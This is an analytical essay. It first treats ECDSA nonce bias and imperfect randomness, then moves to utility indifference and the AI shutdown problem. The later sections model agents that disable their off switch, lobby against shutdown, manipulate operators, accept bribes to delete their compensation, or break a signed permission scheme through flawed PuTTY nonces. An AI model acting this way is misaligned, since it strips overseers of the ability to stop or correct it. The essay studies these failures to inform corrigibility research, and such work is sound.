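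On the curve P-256, n is about 2²²⁴ less than 2²⁵⁶. If a signer reduces a uniformly random 256-bit string modulo n, the smallest 2²²⁴ or so nonces are twice as likely as the others, and δ is about 2⁻³². This fails NIST's test. After a million signatures, the bound still limits the increase in an attacker's chance of success to about one in 4,096, but after 2³² signatures it reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

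An empty bound doesn't prove that an attack exists. Each such signature reveals a little over 2⁻³³ bits about the key, so it takes about 2⁴¹ signatures, or two trillion, to determine the key (own calculation, by counting bits). Finding the key would be harder still. Bleichenbacher's method measures an average bias, which is only about 2⁻³² here, so the attacker would need around 2⁶⁴ signatures just to recognize a correct guess.

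The same shortcut is harmless on P-384, where n is so close to a power of two that plain reduction leaves a distance from uniform of about 2⁻¹⁹⁴. NIST's rules for generating private keys by this method therefore require no extra bits on P-384, but on P-256 they require 288 bits and recommend 352. NIST also allows signers to avoid the skew entirely by drawing exactly as many bits as n has and discarding any result outside the range, which on P-256 happens about once in four billion draws.

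### Missing bits in the key and in the nonces

A nonce whose top three bits are always zero still has 253 unpredictable bits, but its statistical distance from uniform is 7/8, because a uniform nonce would fall outside the permitted range seven times in eight. After two signatures the qδ bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A guessing argument gives a useful bound for more signatures, and it also shows why leaking nonce bits is so much worse than leaking key bits (own derivation).

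Suppose that a forger with some fixed computing power succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸ when the secrets are perfect, and that l bits of the private key then leak. A forger who hasn't seen the leaked bits can guess them correctly with probability 2⁻ˡ, and so succeeds at least 2⁻ˡ times as often as one who has seen them. The forger who has seen them therefore succeeds with probability at most 2ˡ × 2⁻¹²⁸, however many signatures the key has made.

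If l bits of every nonce leak instead, the uninformed forger has to guess l bits for each of the q signatures and gets them all right with probability 2^(−lq). The guarantee can lose a factor of up to 2^(lq). For a leak of four bits the limits are:

| Signatures | Forger's success, four key bits leaked | Forger's success, four bits of every nonce leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 2⁻¹²⁴ | at most 2⁻¹²⁴ |
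| 8 | at most 2⁻¹²⁴ | at most 2⁻⁹⁶ |
| 16 | at most 2⁻¹²⁴ | at most 2⁻⁶⁴ |
| 32 | at most 2⁻¹²⁴ | no limit |

With a four-bit leak per signature, the nonce argument gives no security guarantee after 32 signatures, although the leak determines a 256-bit key only after about 64. The two numbers differ because known methods can compute d from dG in roughly 2¹²⁸ steps without any leak, so a 256-bit curve offers only about 128 bits of security. After 48 signatures, the guessing argument gives no guarantee, even though 2⁶⁴ keys still fit the leaked bits.

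Attackers use guessing too. In *Guessing Bits*, Sun, Espitau and colleagues (2022) try every value of a few bits of the private key and solve an easier lattice problem for each. They can also guess extra nonce bits, but this usually works slightly worse. They note that lattice attacks generally reveal either the whole key or nothing. As the number of signatures grows, a forger's real chance of success therefore stays near zero and then jumps. In the attack by Gao and colleagues, the jump for four-bit leaks comes at close to 64 signatures.

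Dodis and Yu (2012), in *Overcoming Weak Expectations*, prove a general version of the guessing argument. A secret lacks at most d bits of "min-entropy" if no value is more than 2ᵈ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. The attacker's average chance of success is then at most 2ᵈ times what it would be with a uniform secret, because no term in the average grows by more than that factor. If we treat the private key and all q nonces as one long secret, a flaw of d bits in each nonce means the whole secret can lack up to dq bits.

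Statistical distance and missing entropy can give completely different measures of how serious a flaw is. The next table shows both bounds for four flawed generators on P-256, starting from a forger's success probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ (own calculations).

| Flaw in the generator | Statistical distance | Missing bits per nonce | Distance bound empty after | Entropy bound empty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
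| Outputs a fixed number one time in a million | 0.000001 | 236 | 1,000,000 signatures | 1 signature |
| Reduces a plain 256-bit string | 2⁻³² | 1 | 4.3 billion | 128 |
| First bit is 0 with probability 50.1% | 0.001 | 0.003 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Top three bits are always 0 | 7/8 | 3 | 2 | 43 |

Both bounds are valid, so a designer can use whichever is stronger. Statistical distance works better for a generator that is nearly always right but occasionally fails badly, and missing entropy works better for one that is always slightly wrong. For example, if the first bit of each nonce takes one value 50.1% of the time, then under the missing-entropy bound a thousand signatures multiply the forger's chance of success by at most 1.002¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 7.4, which is negligible if that chance was originally 2⁻¹²⁸.

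### Which applications tolerate imperfect randomness

The factor of 2ᵈ applies to any task where the attacker must produce something unpredictable, such as a forged signature. One of Dodis and Yu's examples is a message authentication code, a tag that lets two people who share a key detect altered messages. The key is a pair (a, b), and the tag for message x is ax + b. With a uniform 256-bit key, a forger succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. If the key lacks ten bits, that probability can rise to 2⁻¹¹⁸.

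Secrecy can fail much faster as the key departs from uniform. In a one-time pad, the sender combines each bit of the message with one bit of a random key, flipping the message bit if the key bit is 1. The pad is perfectly secret when the key is uniform. If the first key bit is always 0 and the rest are uniform, the key is only one bit short of full min-entropy, but anyone who sees the encrypted message can read the first bit of the original.

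The 2ᵈ argument fails here because secrecy depends on the attacker's advantage over a coin toss, which can be negative. An attacker who assumes that the first message bit was sent unchanged is always right when the key bit is 0 and always wrong when it is 1. These cases cancel out only when the key bit is uniform.

Some encryption schemes lie in between. Dodis and Yu show that the attacker's advantage with a flawed key is at most

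√(2ᵈ × the average of f² under a uniform key),

where f is now the advantage over a coin toss, which can be negative. Squaring removes the cancellation, so this bound is useful only if f² is small on average. For encryption that mixes new randomness into every message, it is. An attacker who can request encryptions can rehearse on a message of their own choosing, see whether their method is right or wrong for this key, and reverse their answer in the real attack if the rehearsal failed. If the original advantage for a given key is f, the two-stage attack has advantage 2f². Since the scheme is secure against two-stage attacks as well, the average of f² must be tiny. The one-time pad uses each key once and leaves no room for a rehearsal.

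If ideal security is 2⁻¹²⁸ and the key is missing four bits, a forger succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁴, and an attacker's advantage against this kind of encryption is at most about 2⁻⁶². There is no comparable bound for the one-time pad. Skorski (2017), in *Optimal Overcoming Weak Expectations*, later showed that a flawed key works in these intermediate applications if and only if it has enough smooth collision entropy.

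*On the (Im)possibility of Cryptography with Imperfect Randomness* (Dodis, Ong and colleagues, 2004) proves an earlier and harsher result. It assumes a source in which each bit is 0 with probability very close to one half, whatever the other bits are, but someone who knows the cryptographic scheme may choose the small deviations. No scheme for encryption, secret sharing or bit commitment is secure for every such source, no matter which problems are assumed to be hard.

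Bit commitment shows how the proof works. A sender commits to 0 or 1 by publishing a string computed from the bit and some randomness r. The string must hide the bit, and the sender must be unable to change the bit later. Suppose that for many values of r, committing to 0 gives a different string from committing to 1. Then there is a position at which the two strings differ for many r. An adversary can make half of the values of r slightly more likely, chosen so that a 1 appears in that position noticeably more often for one commitment than for the other. The commitment then no longer hides the bit. To prevent this, the two strings must be identical for almost every r, but then the sender can open the commitment as either bit.

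Encryption loses security gradually as its randomness gets further from uniform. The adversary's source in this proof is at statistical distance δ from uniform, where ½ + δ is the total probability of the favored half, so no application loses more than δ (own calculation). *On the (Im)Possibility of Tamper-Resilient Cryptography* reports that an attacker who can tamper with each random bit with probability p can break any secure encryption scheme with probability p, so this loss also goes to zero as the randomness improves. But cryptographers want the loss to fall to something like 2⁻¹²⁸ as keys get longer, and longer keys don't achieve that when the flaw in the randomness stays the same.

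The impossibility result does not extend to signatures. Dodis, Ong and colleagues construct a signature scheme that works with imperfect sources, provided that certain one-way functions stay hard to invert when their inputs come from such a source. The scheme they adapt draws new secrets as it signs, so a forger has to break one of them, and a flaw of d bits per secret should weaken the security guarantee by a factor of roughly q × 2ᵈ (own estimate). ECDSA lacks this robustness because every nonce protects the same private key, and the factor can reach 2^(dq).

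Encryption seems to need randomness that is nearly perfect or can be made so. *Differential privacy with imperfect randomness* (Dodis, López-Alt and colleagues, 2012) cites a theorem of Bosley and Dodis that a fixed procedure can extract nearly k almost uniform bits from any source good enough to produce a key for encrypting k bits. Differential privacy adds noise to published statistics so that one person's data changes the probability of any result only by a limited factor. It can work with sources too flawed for encryption, a finding that *Privacy with Imperfect Randomness* (Dodis and Yao) describes as somewhat surprising.

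### Repairing or replacing the random nonce

Surplus bits correct the skew from reduction, provided the bits themselves are uniform. If they aren't, the signer can first pass them through a randomness extractor, a function that uses a public random seed to turn a long, partly predictable string into a shorter, nearly uniform one. Dodis, Pietrzak and Wichs state that, in general, the input's min-entropy must exceed the output's length by 2 log₂(1/δ) bits. A 256-bit nonce with δ = 2⁻⁶⁴ would therefore need an input with 384 bits of min-entropy.

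For the keys of signatures and authentication codes, they found a method that needs much less entropy. To derive a 128-bit authentication key with a security of 2⁻⁶⁴, the general method needs 256 bits of min-entropy, whereas theirs needs 138 and gives 2⁻⁶²·⁴. Their method allows the output to lack about a bit of entropy, which weakens security by a factor of about two. That loss is small for a key, which the signer draws once. With ECDSA nonces, security could fall by a factor of two with each signature, so 128 signatures could use up 128 bits of security (own derivation).

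Signers can also switch to the deterministic nonces of RFC 6979, *Deterministic DSA and ECDSA* (Pornin, 2013). The standard starts from the requirement that k be random and uniform. To meet it, the signer seeds a pseudorandom generator with the private key and the message's hash and draws as many bits as n has, repeating the draw until the result lies between 1 and n − 1.

This replaces the assumption that the nonces are close to uniform with the assumption that nobody who lacks the private key can tell them from uniform. If no feasible attacker can tell all q nonces from uniform ones with an advantage above η, a feasible forger gains at most about η instead of qδ (own derivation). A strict proof needs more care, because the private key also appears in the signing equation, and such generators are usually assumed to have a seed that appears nowhere else.

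The newer scheme EdDSA specifies deterministic nonces. Its common version, Ed25519, reduces a 512-bit hash modulo a number of about 252 bits. The hash is therefore about 260 bits longer than the modulus, whereas in PuTTY's method on P-521 it was nine bits shorter.

A signer with deterministic nonces still needs randomness to generate the private key, but only once. However many signatures follow, an error of δ in that draw raises an attacker's chance of success by at most δ, and a shortage of d bits multiplies it by at most 2ᵈ. This makes the method attractive for cheap devices. A draft from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) mentions that secure random number generation can be difficult on embedded systems and smartcards, although it also cites a finding that smartcards typically have a good generator built in.

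The signer's hardware can still leak a deterministic nonce through side channels. NIST warns of this for both deterministic ECDSA and EdDSA. It also warns of faults, which it considers a particular concern for hardware, embedded devices and smartcards.

A fault attack exploits the repetition of the nonce. The attacker has the same message signed twice and disturbs the second run, perhaps with a voltage glitch, so that the device computes a wrong value r′ in place of r. Both runs use the same k and the same h, so

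s k = h + r d and s′ k = h + r′ d (mod n).

These are two equations in two unknowns, and the attacker can solve them for the key. With random nonces, the second run would have used a different k. NIST advises implementers to verify the curve arithmetic, and a device that checks each signature before releasing it would catch this fault. The IRTF draft covers "hedged" signatures, which mix new random noise into the deterministic calculation so that two runs on the same message no longer share a nonce, provided the noise is good. If the noise fails, the private key and the message still determine a nonce that outsiders can't predict.

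## Utility indifference with a slightly wrong compensatory reward

Utility indifference relies on an exact compensatory reward to make an agent indifferent to being shut down, so it can fail even without an outside attacker. If the reward is slightly wrong, the agent gains a little by interfering with its off switch. Whether it interferes depends on how that gain compares with the disadvantages of interfering.

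### The shutdown problem

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it usually achieves less of the goal once it is off. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at any sign of defection. The threat doesn't stop the AI from misbehaving, because it can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore looked for a way to make the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

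*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) formalized this idea as the shutdown problem. An agent has a shutdown button and a normal goal, which its programmers may have specified badly. The agent should pursue its normal goal until somebody presses the button, and then shut down. It should have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and any new agents it builds should obey the button too.

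In their model, the agent takes a first action, a, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action, which may be to shut down. One utility function, U_N, scores outcomes by the normal goal, and another, U_S, scores how well the agent shuts down. The task is to combine them into a single utility function U whose average the agent maximizes. After action a, the probability of a press is p(a), and the agent expects a U_N of v(a) if nobody presses.

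### A fixed payoff for shutting down

The simplest design pays the agent a fixed utility c for shutting down after a press. From action a the agent then expects

(1 − p(a)) v(a) + p(a) c.

Soares and colleagues prove two theorems about c. The first concerns actions that set back the agent's normal goal but make a press less likely, such as deceiving the programmers. For any such action, the agent prefers it to leaving the button alone if c is low enough. The second shows that if c is high enough, the agent will accept a setback to its normal goal to make a press more likely. An agent that can't reach the button itself might then do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

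Suppose an agent expects a payoff of 100 if nobody presses its shutdown button and c if somebody does, and the probability of a press is 0.10. The agent can disable the button at a cost of 0.02, which guarantees it 99.98. It prefers this to leaving the button alone, which yields 90 + 0.1c on average, whenever c is below 99.8. If another action raises the probability of a press to 0.20 at the same cost, the agent prefers that action to leaving the probability unchanged whenever c is above 100.2. If c is between 99.8 and 100.2, the agent does better by taking neither action.

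Soares and colleagues suggest setting c to the most utility the agent can get without a press, here 100. They add in footnote 5 that a value close to this may be enough if manipulation would lose the agent a lot of utility, but that c has to be closer the smaller that loss is.

A fixed payoff that is right at first may become wrong as the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery, its prospects without a shutdown improve, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. After a setback, it has a reason to cause a shutdown. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprints MIRI's more recent account of the problem, makes the same objection that scaling two goals to be equally attractive works only until the agent's options change.

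Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the problem with an agent that runs a car factory and can build ten cars in each time step. Each petrol car adds 2 points to the agent's score before the public presses a "stop petrol cars" button and subtracts 2 points afterwards. Each electric car always adds 1 point. The public will press the button after the sixth step unless the agent intervenes. In any step, the agent can build one fewer petrol car and lobby to change the date. In this version, it lobbies for a delay.

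Holtman then varied the reward for each electric car after the press. At 2 points, the agent loses nothing from the press and doesn't lobby. At 1.5 points, it lobbies to delay the press and gets a delay of three steps. At 2.5 points, it lobbies for an earlier press and gets one. Values very close to 2 should also prevent lobbying, since each attempt uses up a tenth of a step's output.

### A payment that adjusts itself

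Armstrong's idea was that the programmers needn't work out the balance in advance, because the agent can calculate it. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, an agent that has taken action a receives U_S + f(a) after a press, where the compensatory reward f is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, which is v(a). The second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down, so that high expected utility from shutdown gives it no reason to seek one. After a press, the agent still shuts down properly because f depends only on its first action and so adds the same amount to every remaining choice.

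U_S + f(a) averages v(a). The agent therefore expects v(a) whether or not somebody presses the button, so E[U; a] = v(a), which doesn't depend on the probability of a press. This is the core of the paper's fourth theorem, which states that the agent always prefers the action with the higher v. If disabling the button lowers the agent's expected score on the normal goal by a billionth of a point and brings no other benefit, the agent won't do it.

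### An error in the payment

Suppose that the agent receives f(a) + e instead of f(a), where e is a fixed error. Its expected utility becomes

E[U; a] = (1 − p(a)) v(a) + p(a) (v(a) + e) = v(a) + p(a) e.

The probability of a press is back in the agent's calculation, with weight e. If a manipulative action costs χ by the normal goal and changes the probability from p to p′, the agent gains (p′ − p) e − χ by taking it. It manipulates as soon as (p′ − p) e exceeds χ, so the tolerance for errors in the harmful direction is

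T = χ / |p′ − p|,

the cost of the manipulation divided by the change in probability it buys (own derivation).

In the earlier example, disabling the button lowers the probability of a press from 0.10 to 0 and carries a utility penalty of 0.02, so the tolerance is 0.2.

| Error e | Cost of disabling | Value of leaving the button alone | Value of disabling it | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
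| −0.1 | 0.02 | 99.99 | 99.98 | leaves it alone |
| −0.3 | 0.02 | 99.97 | 99.98 | disables it |
| −0.1 | 0.001 | 99.99 | 99.999 | disables it |

If disabling the button loses the agent 0.02 in reward, a compensatory reward that is 0.1 too small does no harm, because the agent still leaves the button alone. If the compensatory reward is 0.3 too small, the agent disables the button for a gain of 0.01, a ten-thousandth of the reward it expects to earn, and the programmers lose their off switch. The same thing happens whenever options nearly tie in expected reward but differ greatly in harm. If the agent finds a way to disable the button that loses it only 0.001, the largest safe shortfall drops to 0.01, and a shortfall of 0.1 is then enough to make the agent disable the button.

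Soares and colleagues describe this relationship in their footnote, but for the fixed payoff c. With a fixed payoff, the tolerance is instead (1 − p′) χ / |p′ − p|, because the agent loses χ by manipulating only if nobody presses the button (own derivation). The two formulas agree for disabling the button. For an action that makes a press certain, the tolerance under the fixed payoff is zero, because the agent never loses χ and any overpayment, however small, is enough to make it take the action.

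Whether the fourth theorem's guarantee is graceful depends on how the agent can interfere with the button. If every way of interfering reduces the agent's utility by at least 0.2 per unit of change in the probability of a press, errors below 0.2 cause no loss of safety. If the agent can make this reduction as small as it likes, any nonzero error makes some manipulation worthwhile, and the guarantee is knife-edge. A more capable agent will probably find manipulations that sacrifice less utility, so an error that did no harm in testing could become dangerous even if the compensatory reward stays the same.

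When presses are rare, a compensatory reward that is too high changes the agent's behavior at a smaller error than one that is too low. An agent that faces a 10% chance of a press can raise that chance by ninety percentage points but lower it by at most ten. Suppose the agent must give up 0.02 in reward either to guarantee a press or to disable the button. It will provoke a press if the compensatory reward is 0.023 too high, but it will disable the button only if the reward is more than 0.2 too low. Designers might therefore choose to set the reward slightly too low. But Holtman thinks that silently disabling the button is more dangerous than pressing it, and I agree, since a needless shutdown at least leaves the operators in control.

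The compensatory reward must also be more accurate when the agent plans further ahead. Suppose the programmers press the button with probability 0.001 on any given day, and disabling it lowers the agent's utility by 0.02. An agent that looks one day ahead would disable the button only if the compensatory reward were too low by more than 20. Over a thousand days, the chance of a press adds up to 63%, much as small leaks add up in ECDSA. The agent can remove all of this risk by disabling the button once, so it would do so if the reward were too low by more than about 0.03 (own calculation, assuming the same error whenever the press comes).

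Nearly exact compensation is much better than none. If the agent got nothing for shutting down, e would be −100, and it would give up as many as 10 points to remove a 10% chance of a press. When e is −0.3, it will give up no more than 0.03. Approximate compensation therefore rules out schemes that would lose the agent more than that, such as a long campaign of deception, but it gives little protection if the agent can disable the button by changing one line in a configuration file.

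### Payments that are wrong by different amounts

So far the error in the compensation has been the same for every action. If it depends on the action, the agent maximizes v(a) + p(a) e(a), and it can gain without changing the probability of a press. For example, suppose two plans both leave a 10% chance of a press, and the first plan's compensation is correct. The second plan is worth 0.02 less by the normal goal, but its compensation is 0.5 too high. The agent picks the second plan because the error adds 10% of 0.5, or 0.05, which is more than the 0.02 it loses.

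A limit on the size of the errors now gives weaker protection. If no error exceeds ε in either direction, the compensatory reward might be too small when the agent leaves the button alone and too large when it manipulates the button. The agent can then gain as much as (p + p′) ε − χ from manipulation, so the tolerance falls from χ / |p′ − p| to χ / (p + p′) (own derivation). For an action that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.20, with χ = 0.02, the tolerance falls from 0.2 to 0.067. For an action that disables the button, p′ is zero and the tolerance doesn't change.

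The average error in the compensatory reward is a poor guide to how the agent will behave. Suppose that the agent compares a million plans, each with a 10% chance of a press, and that the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. An auditor who samples plans at random will find no bias and mostly small errors. But the largest excess reward among the million plans will be about 0.49, which adds 0.049 to that plan's expected reward, so the agent will give up more than 0.04 of its normal goal to get it. The agent then also has a reason to make a press more likely, since it receives the excess only if somebody presses. Raising the chance of a press to 90% would raise the expected gain to 0.44.

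Holtman warns of a similar effect in agents with imperfect models of the world. Unless the agent discounts outcomes it is unsure of, it has an incentive to find the weak parts of its model and exploit the noise in their predictions. A compensatory reward is also a prediction about a future that pressing the button prevents, so the agent may never find out that it was wrong.

Errors in the compensation can be much smaller than the agent's mistakes about the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, point out that when an agent's model of the world is wrong, the designers should still use that model to calculate the compensation. An agent that wrongly expects to earn 150 should receive 150 after a press, even if it would really have earned 100. In the formula for E[U; a], e is therefore the gap between the payment and what the agent expects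 to earn, which can be 0 even if the agent is badly mistaken.

I think this is the best answer to the worry about small errors, but it works only if the same calculation produces both the agent's plans and its compensation. If programmers estimate the compensation themselves, or train a separate network to estimate it, it will differ from the value the agent uses in planning. The two may also differ if the agent searches harder when it plans than when it calculates its compensation, because a better search finds better plans and so raises the value it expects if the button isn't pressed.

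### Manipulation that costs nothing

Every tolerance so far has assumed that the agent loses something by interfering with the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much depends on that assumption. It examines a different approach to shutdown, in which an agent is uncertain about what humans value and obeys them because it can learn about those values from their instructions. This works if the agent is uncertain in the right way. Carey asked what happens if the programmers made a mistake in the agent's reward function.

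In his games, there is a 10% chance that a sign error in the reward function makes the agent count the human's large losses as large gains. The human's values also depend on a number that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the error is disastrous only when the number is 1. So 5% of cases could end in disaster, which would cost the human 50 points. The agent has hard-wired code that makes it shut down if it reaches a "button state" and the human tells it to. But the agent can take a route that avoids the button state, and it does so when it has the faulty reward function and is not compensated. If the designers instead offer a large fixed reward for shutting down, the agent shuts down even when its reward function is correct, and nobody gains anything.

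Carey then adds a simple form of indifference, in which shutting down earns the agent whatever it would have expected to earn on reaching the button state. The two versions of this game differ slightly in the agent's reward for avoiding that state. In game 3c, the agent gets slightly less reward for avoiding the button state than for going through it. The faulty agent therefore goes through it and obeys the instruction to shut down, and the human can expect to earn 0.9 on average. In game 3d, the agent gets a trivial reward for avoiding the button state, perhaps because it can put the button's hardware to another use, so the faulty agent avoids it. That 5% risk of losing 50 points subtracts 2.5 from the human's average, and since no outcome of the game is worth more than 2, the human expects to lose points under any strategy.

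In Game 3d, the agent avoids the button even when the compensation is exact. Because χ is negative, the agent has a reason to avoid the button whatever compensation it receives, and by the fourth theorem of Soares and colleagues, it always prefers the action with the higher v. The compensated agent in Holtman's factory is also sensitive to the sign of a small effect. It neither presses nor disables the button when doing so reduces car production in that step by 1%, but it does one or the other when that raises production by 1%.

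When interference brings neither loss nor gain, Holtman's agent has no preference between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone. Carey points out more generally that if designers keep an agent exactly indifferent, its choice of action will often be undefined. They could have it break ties by deferring to the human. But an agent that is indifferent about shutdown faces a tie whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown, so it would constantly ask for instructions, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unresolved.

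At an exact tie, the tie-breaking rule determines the choice only if the error e is zero. Any nonzero error makes one side preferred, so the tolerance is zero.

Designers can make larger errors in the compensatory reward tolerable by increasing the resources the agent would need to disable the button. Holtman suggests having an operations center keep sending the agent permission to continue, signed with a private key that the agent doesn't know. The agent treats the button as pressed when these messages stop. To disable the button, it would have to steal the key or break the signature scheme, either of which should take a lot of resources. But the difficulty depends on details such as how the center generates nonces, the one-time numbers used to make each signature. If it signed with a version of PuTTY that generated flawed nonces for the curve P-521, the agent could compute the key from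 about 60 messages in around a minute.

### Departures from exact balance

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest making the compensatory reward slightly wrong on purpose. They study agents that switch from one reward, R, to another, R′, at a set time. At the switch, the agent gets a compensatory reward C, equal to the most it could still have expected from R minus what it expects from R′. They prove that, with this reward, the agent pursues R alone before the switch and R′ alone after it. But the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting C, so it has no incentive to keep it. They therefore suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) times what the agent expects from R′, for some small ε above zero. This would make C more stable, and they think the agent would "likely" still behave as they proved it does with the exact C.

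We can work out how small ε has to be in their example of a robot at a concert. The robot's job at the entrance is to give wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and two-thirds of attendees are the age they look. Humans check one attendee in a hundred and penalize the robot if it made the wrong decision about that person. Later the robot works at the bar and earns a point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. Without a correction, it gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. With the exact correction, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

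With the modified correction, the robot at the entrance keeps a fraction ε of its interest in selling drinks. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young raises the chance of a penalty from 1/300 to 2/300 and the chance of a sale from 1/300 to 298/300. The robot therefore goes back to giving everyone a wristband once ε exceeds 1/297, or about 0.3% (own calculation). Even an ε of 0.01 would undo the correction completely. If humans checked one attendee in ten, the robot would be penalized for mistakes more often, and the correction would work for ε up to 3.7%.

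Holtman deliberately tested a larger error, giving his factory agent only 90% of its compensation so that it would give a little weight to what happens after a press. The agent would no longer build a second assembly line that nobody could switch off. But its compensation no longer fully offset the loss from a press, so it began to lobby for a delay again.

Holtman also simulated whether an agent could be bribed to give up its compensatory reward. A visitor, the "Bribal Cat", offered the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted that reward. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied against the button press. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 points, equal to the value of 5,000 petrol cars, for any change to the reward function. With the penalty, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. A higher penalty makes the agent harder to bribe, but if the penalty is too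 high, the agent may devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from meteorites, or pay off anyone who makes a barely credible threat to change it.

Holtman also reports accidental errors in his simulations. In a few runs of the simulator's first version, floating-point inaccuracies made the button press come one step late. This is weak evidence that tiny errors lead to manipulation. Computers usually round numbers at about the sixteenth digit, while the agent gave up a tenth of a step's output to lobby, so rounding alone couldn't have made lobbying worthwhile. The delay may have come from how the simulator timed the event. But rounding could decide an exact tie, such as the one between pressing, disabling and ignoring a button when all three produce the same number of cars.

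### Failures that an exact payment doesn't prevent

Some objections to utility indifference apply even when the compensatory reward is exactly right. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5 points. It could also build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected score given no press is 10, and the compensatory reward f raises its expected score after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", because the agent acts as if arranging a press after bad luck prevented the bad luck.

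With higher stakes, the agent could take wild gambles and have itself shut down whenever it lost. If it can't reach the shutdown button, it might commit to doing something destructive after every setback so that the programmers press the button. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a related design in which the agent treats the probability that the button is pressed as fixed at 25%. When an asteroid will probably hit Earth, this agent resolves to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then plans as though this had cut the chance of a collision to 25%.

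The other objection concerns new machines that the agent builds. An agent that writes software for heavy construction equipment could make the equipment stop when somebody presses the shutdown button. By the fourth theorem, the agent won't set back its normal goal even slightly to add this feature, however terrible the result of leaving it out. Unstoppable equipment greatly lowers the expected U_S after a press, but f subtracts that expected U_S, so the compensation rises by exactly the amount lost. Arbital concludes that designers should never put a negative sign in front of a utility function.

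For the same reason, a compensated agent plans as if nobody would ever press the button. Holtman's agent spends the last step before a press improving a petrol assembly line that it will never use, even though it knows exactly when the press will come.

A small error can help with unstoppable machines. If f subtracts only (1 − ε) of the expected U_S, the agent maximizes v(a) + p(a) ε E[U_S | press, a], so it will give up some of v(a) to keep a future shutdown clean (own derivation). With ε = 0.01, a 10% chance of a press and 50 points of damage from unstoppable machines, it will give up as much as 0.05 points to make the machines stoppable. But it will also give up as much as 0.05 points to make sure that nobody presses the button, and it will choose whichever option requires giving up less. If a clean shutdown scores zero by U_S, the incentive to prevent a press disappears once the machines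 are stoppable.

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* suggests that no better-designed compensatory reward will remove every such failure. It proves that an agent can't robustly be indifferent to an event such as its own shutdown and also make sensible choices between actions that leave the event's probability unchanged.

### Replies from the defenders of indifference

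Calculating the compensation later solves the coin problem. If the agent calculates it at the moment of the press, after seeing the coin land tails, it receives nothing, because it would have received nothing under its normal goal. Its average with the arm is then back to 5, so it has no reason to build the arm. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward depends on everything the agent has observed by the time of the switch, and Holtman's depends on the current state of the world, so neither rewards the agent for building the arm.

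In a causal version of indifference, the agent considers what would follow if something from outside set the button's state, instead of learning about other events from whether somebody pressed it. Armstrong wrote in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* that this version had the same flaw as the asteroid plan, but he removed the claim after a reader objected that only the non-causal version does. Arbital is more cautious about a proposal of this type from Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, because an agent that ignores the real connections between the button and the rest of the world may end up treating the actual world as almost impossible.

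MIRI recently still described the problem as unsolved, and reported that workshops with various mathematicians had produced no really good idea. One reader replied that a known adjustment to Armstrong's proposal already solves the narrow problem of switching an agent's goals without giving it an incentive to control the switch. In the reader's example, Bob earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he reaches Tower Bridge, and Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If somebody presses the button when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, a device adds £10 to his reward to make up for the extra 10 minutes, so he gains nothing by influencing the button.

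The reader acknowledges what this leaves out. Bob won't spend even one extra second to take a route that passes near both places, just as the construction agent won't spend anything on stoppable equipment.

The London example also shows how small errors would matter. If the device overestimates the walk to the cathedral by one minute, Bob is overpaid by £1 after a press. If he could raise the probability of a press from 10% to 90% by persuading Alice to press the button, he would spend up to 48 seconds doing so. If the device instead underestimates the walk by one minute, he would spend up to 6 seconds making sure that nobody presses the button.

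A payment that depends on the situation no longer rewards Bob for managing bad news, but it gives him a new way to profit from the device's errors. Suppose these errors average zero with a standard deviation of £0.10, and Bob can tell when the device is about to overpay him. If he arranges a press in exactly those moments, he gains about £0.04 on average (own calculation).

Holtman claims more than I do. He presents a proof that an improved version of his agent is corrigible in a broad range of possible worlds, well beyond the few toy worlds he simulated. He argues that Soares and colleagues reached their pessimistic conclusion about successors partly because their model puts the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can change it. In his model, the reward function is part of the world and the agent has a reason to protect it. He also adds a penalty that applies before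 the shutdown button is pressed if the agent couldn't carry out a minimally successful shutdown. The penalty doesn't depend on when the button is pressed, so it creates no incentive to lobby.

The proof assumes that no process in the world can overpower the agent's attempts to preserve its reward function, and that physical processes respond identically to agents that differ only in their reward functions. Holtman concedes that the second condition can't hold perfectly in our universe but thinks designers can approximate it so closely that the difference has no practical effect. He also describes a design that avoids the condition. The penalty has gaps as well. His agent could still build an unstoppable machine that makes only petrol engines, because its shutdown goal counts finished cars. For such machines, he relies on the agent's general interest in keeping control of what it builds.

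Other readers of MIRI's account object that its theorems describe agents that maximize the expected value of a single utility function, which they argue people, companies and language models don't do. If they are right, the fragility of exact indifference may have little bearing on the systems that companies build. That fragility may also be a reason to design agents that lack the relevant preferences instead of balancing them, for instance by giving them preferential gaps. An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it prefers neither, and still prefers neither after a small improvement to either one.

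## Safety goals separated by margins

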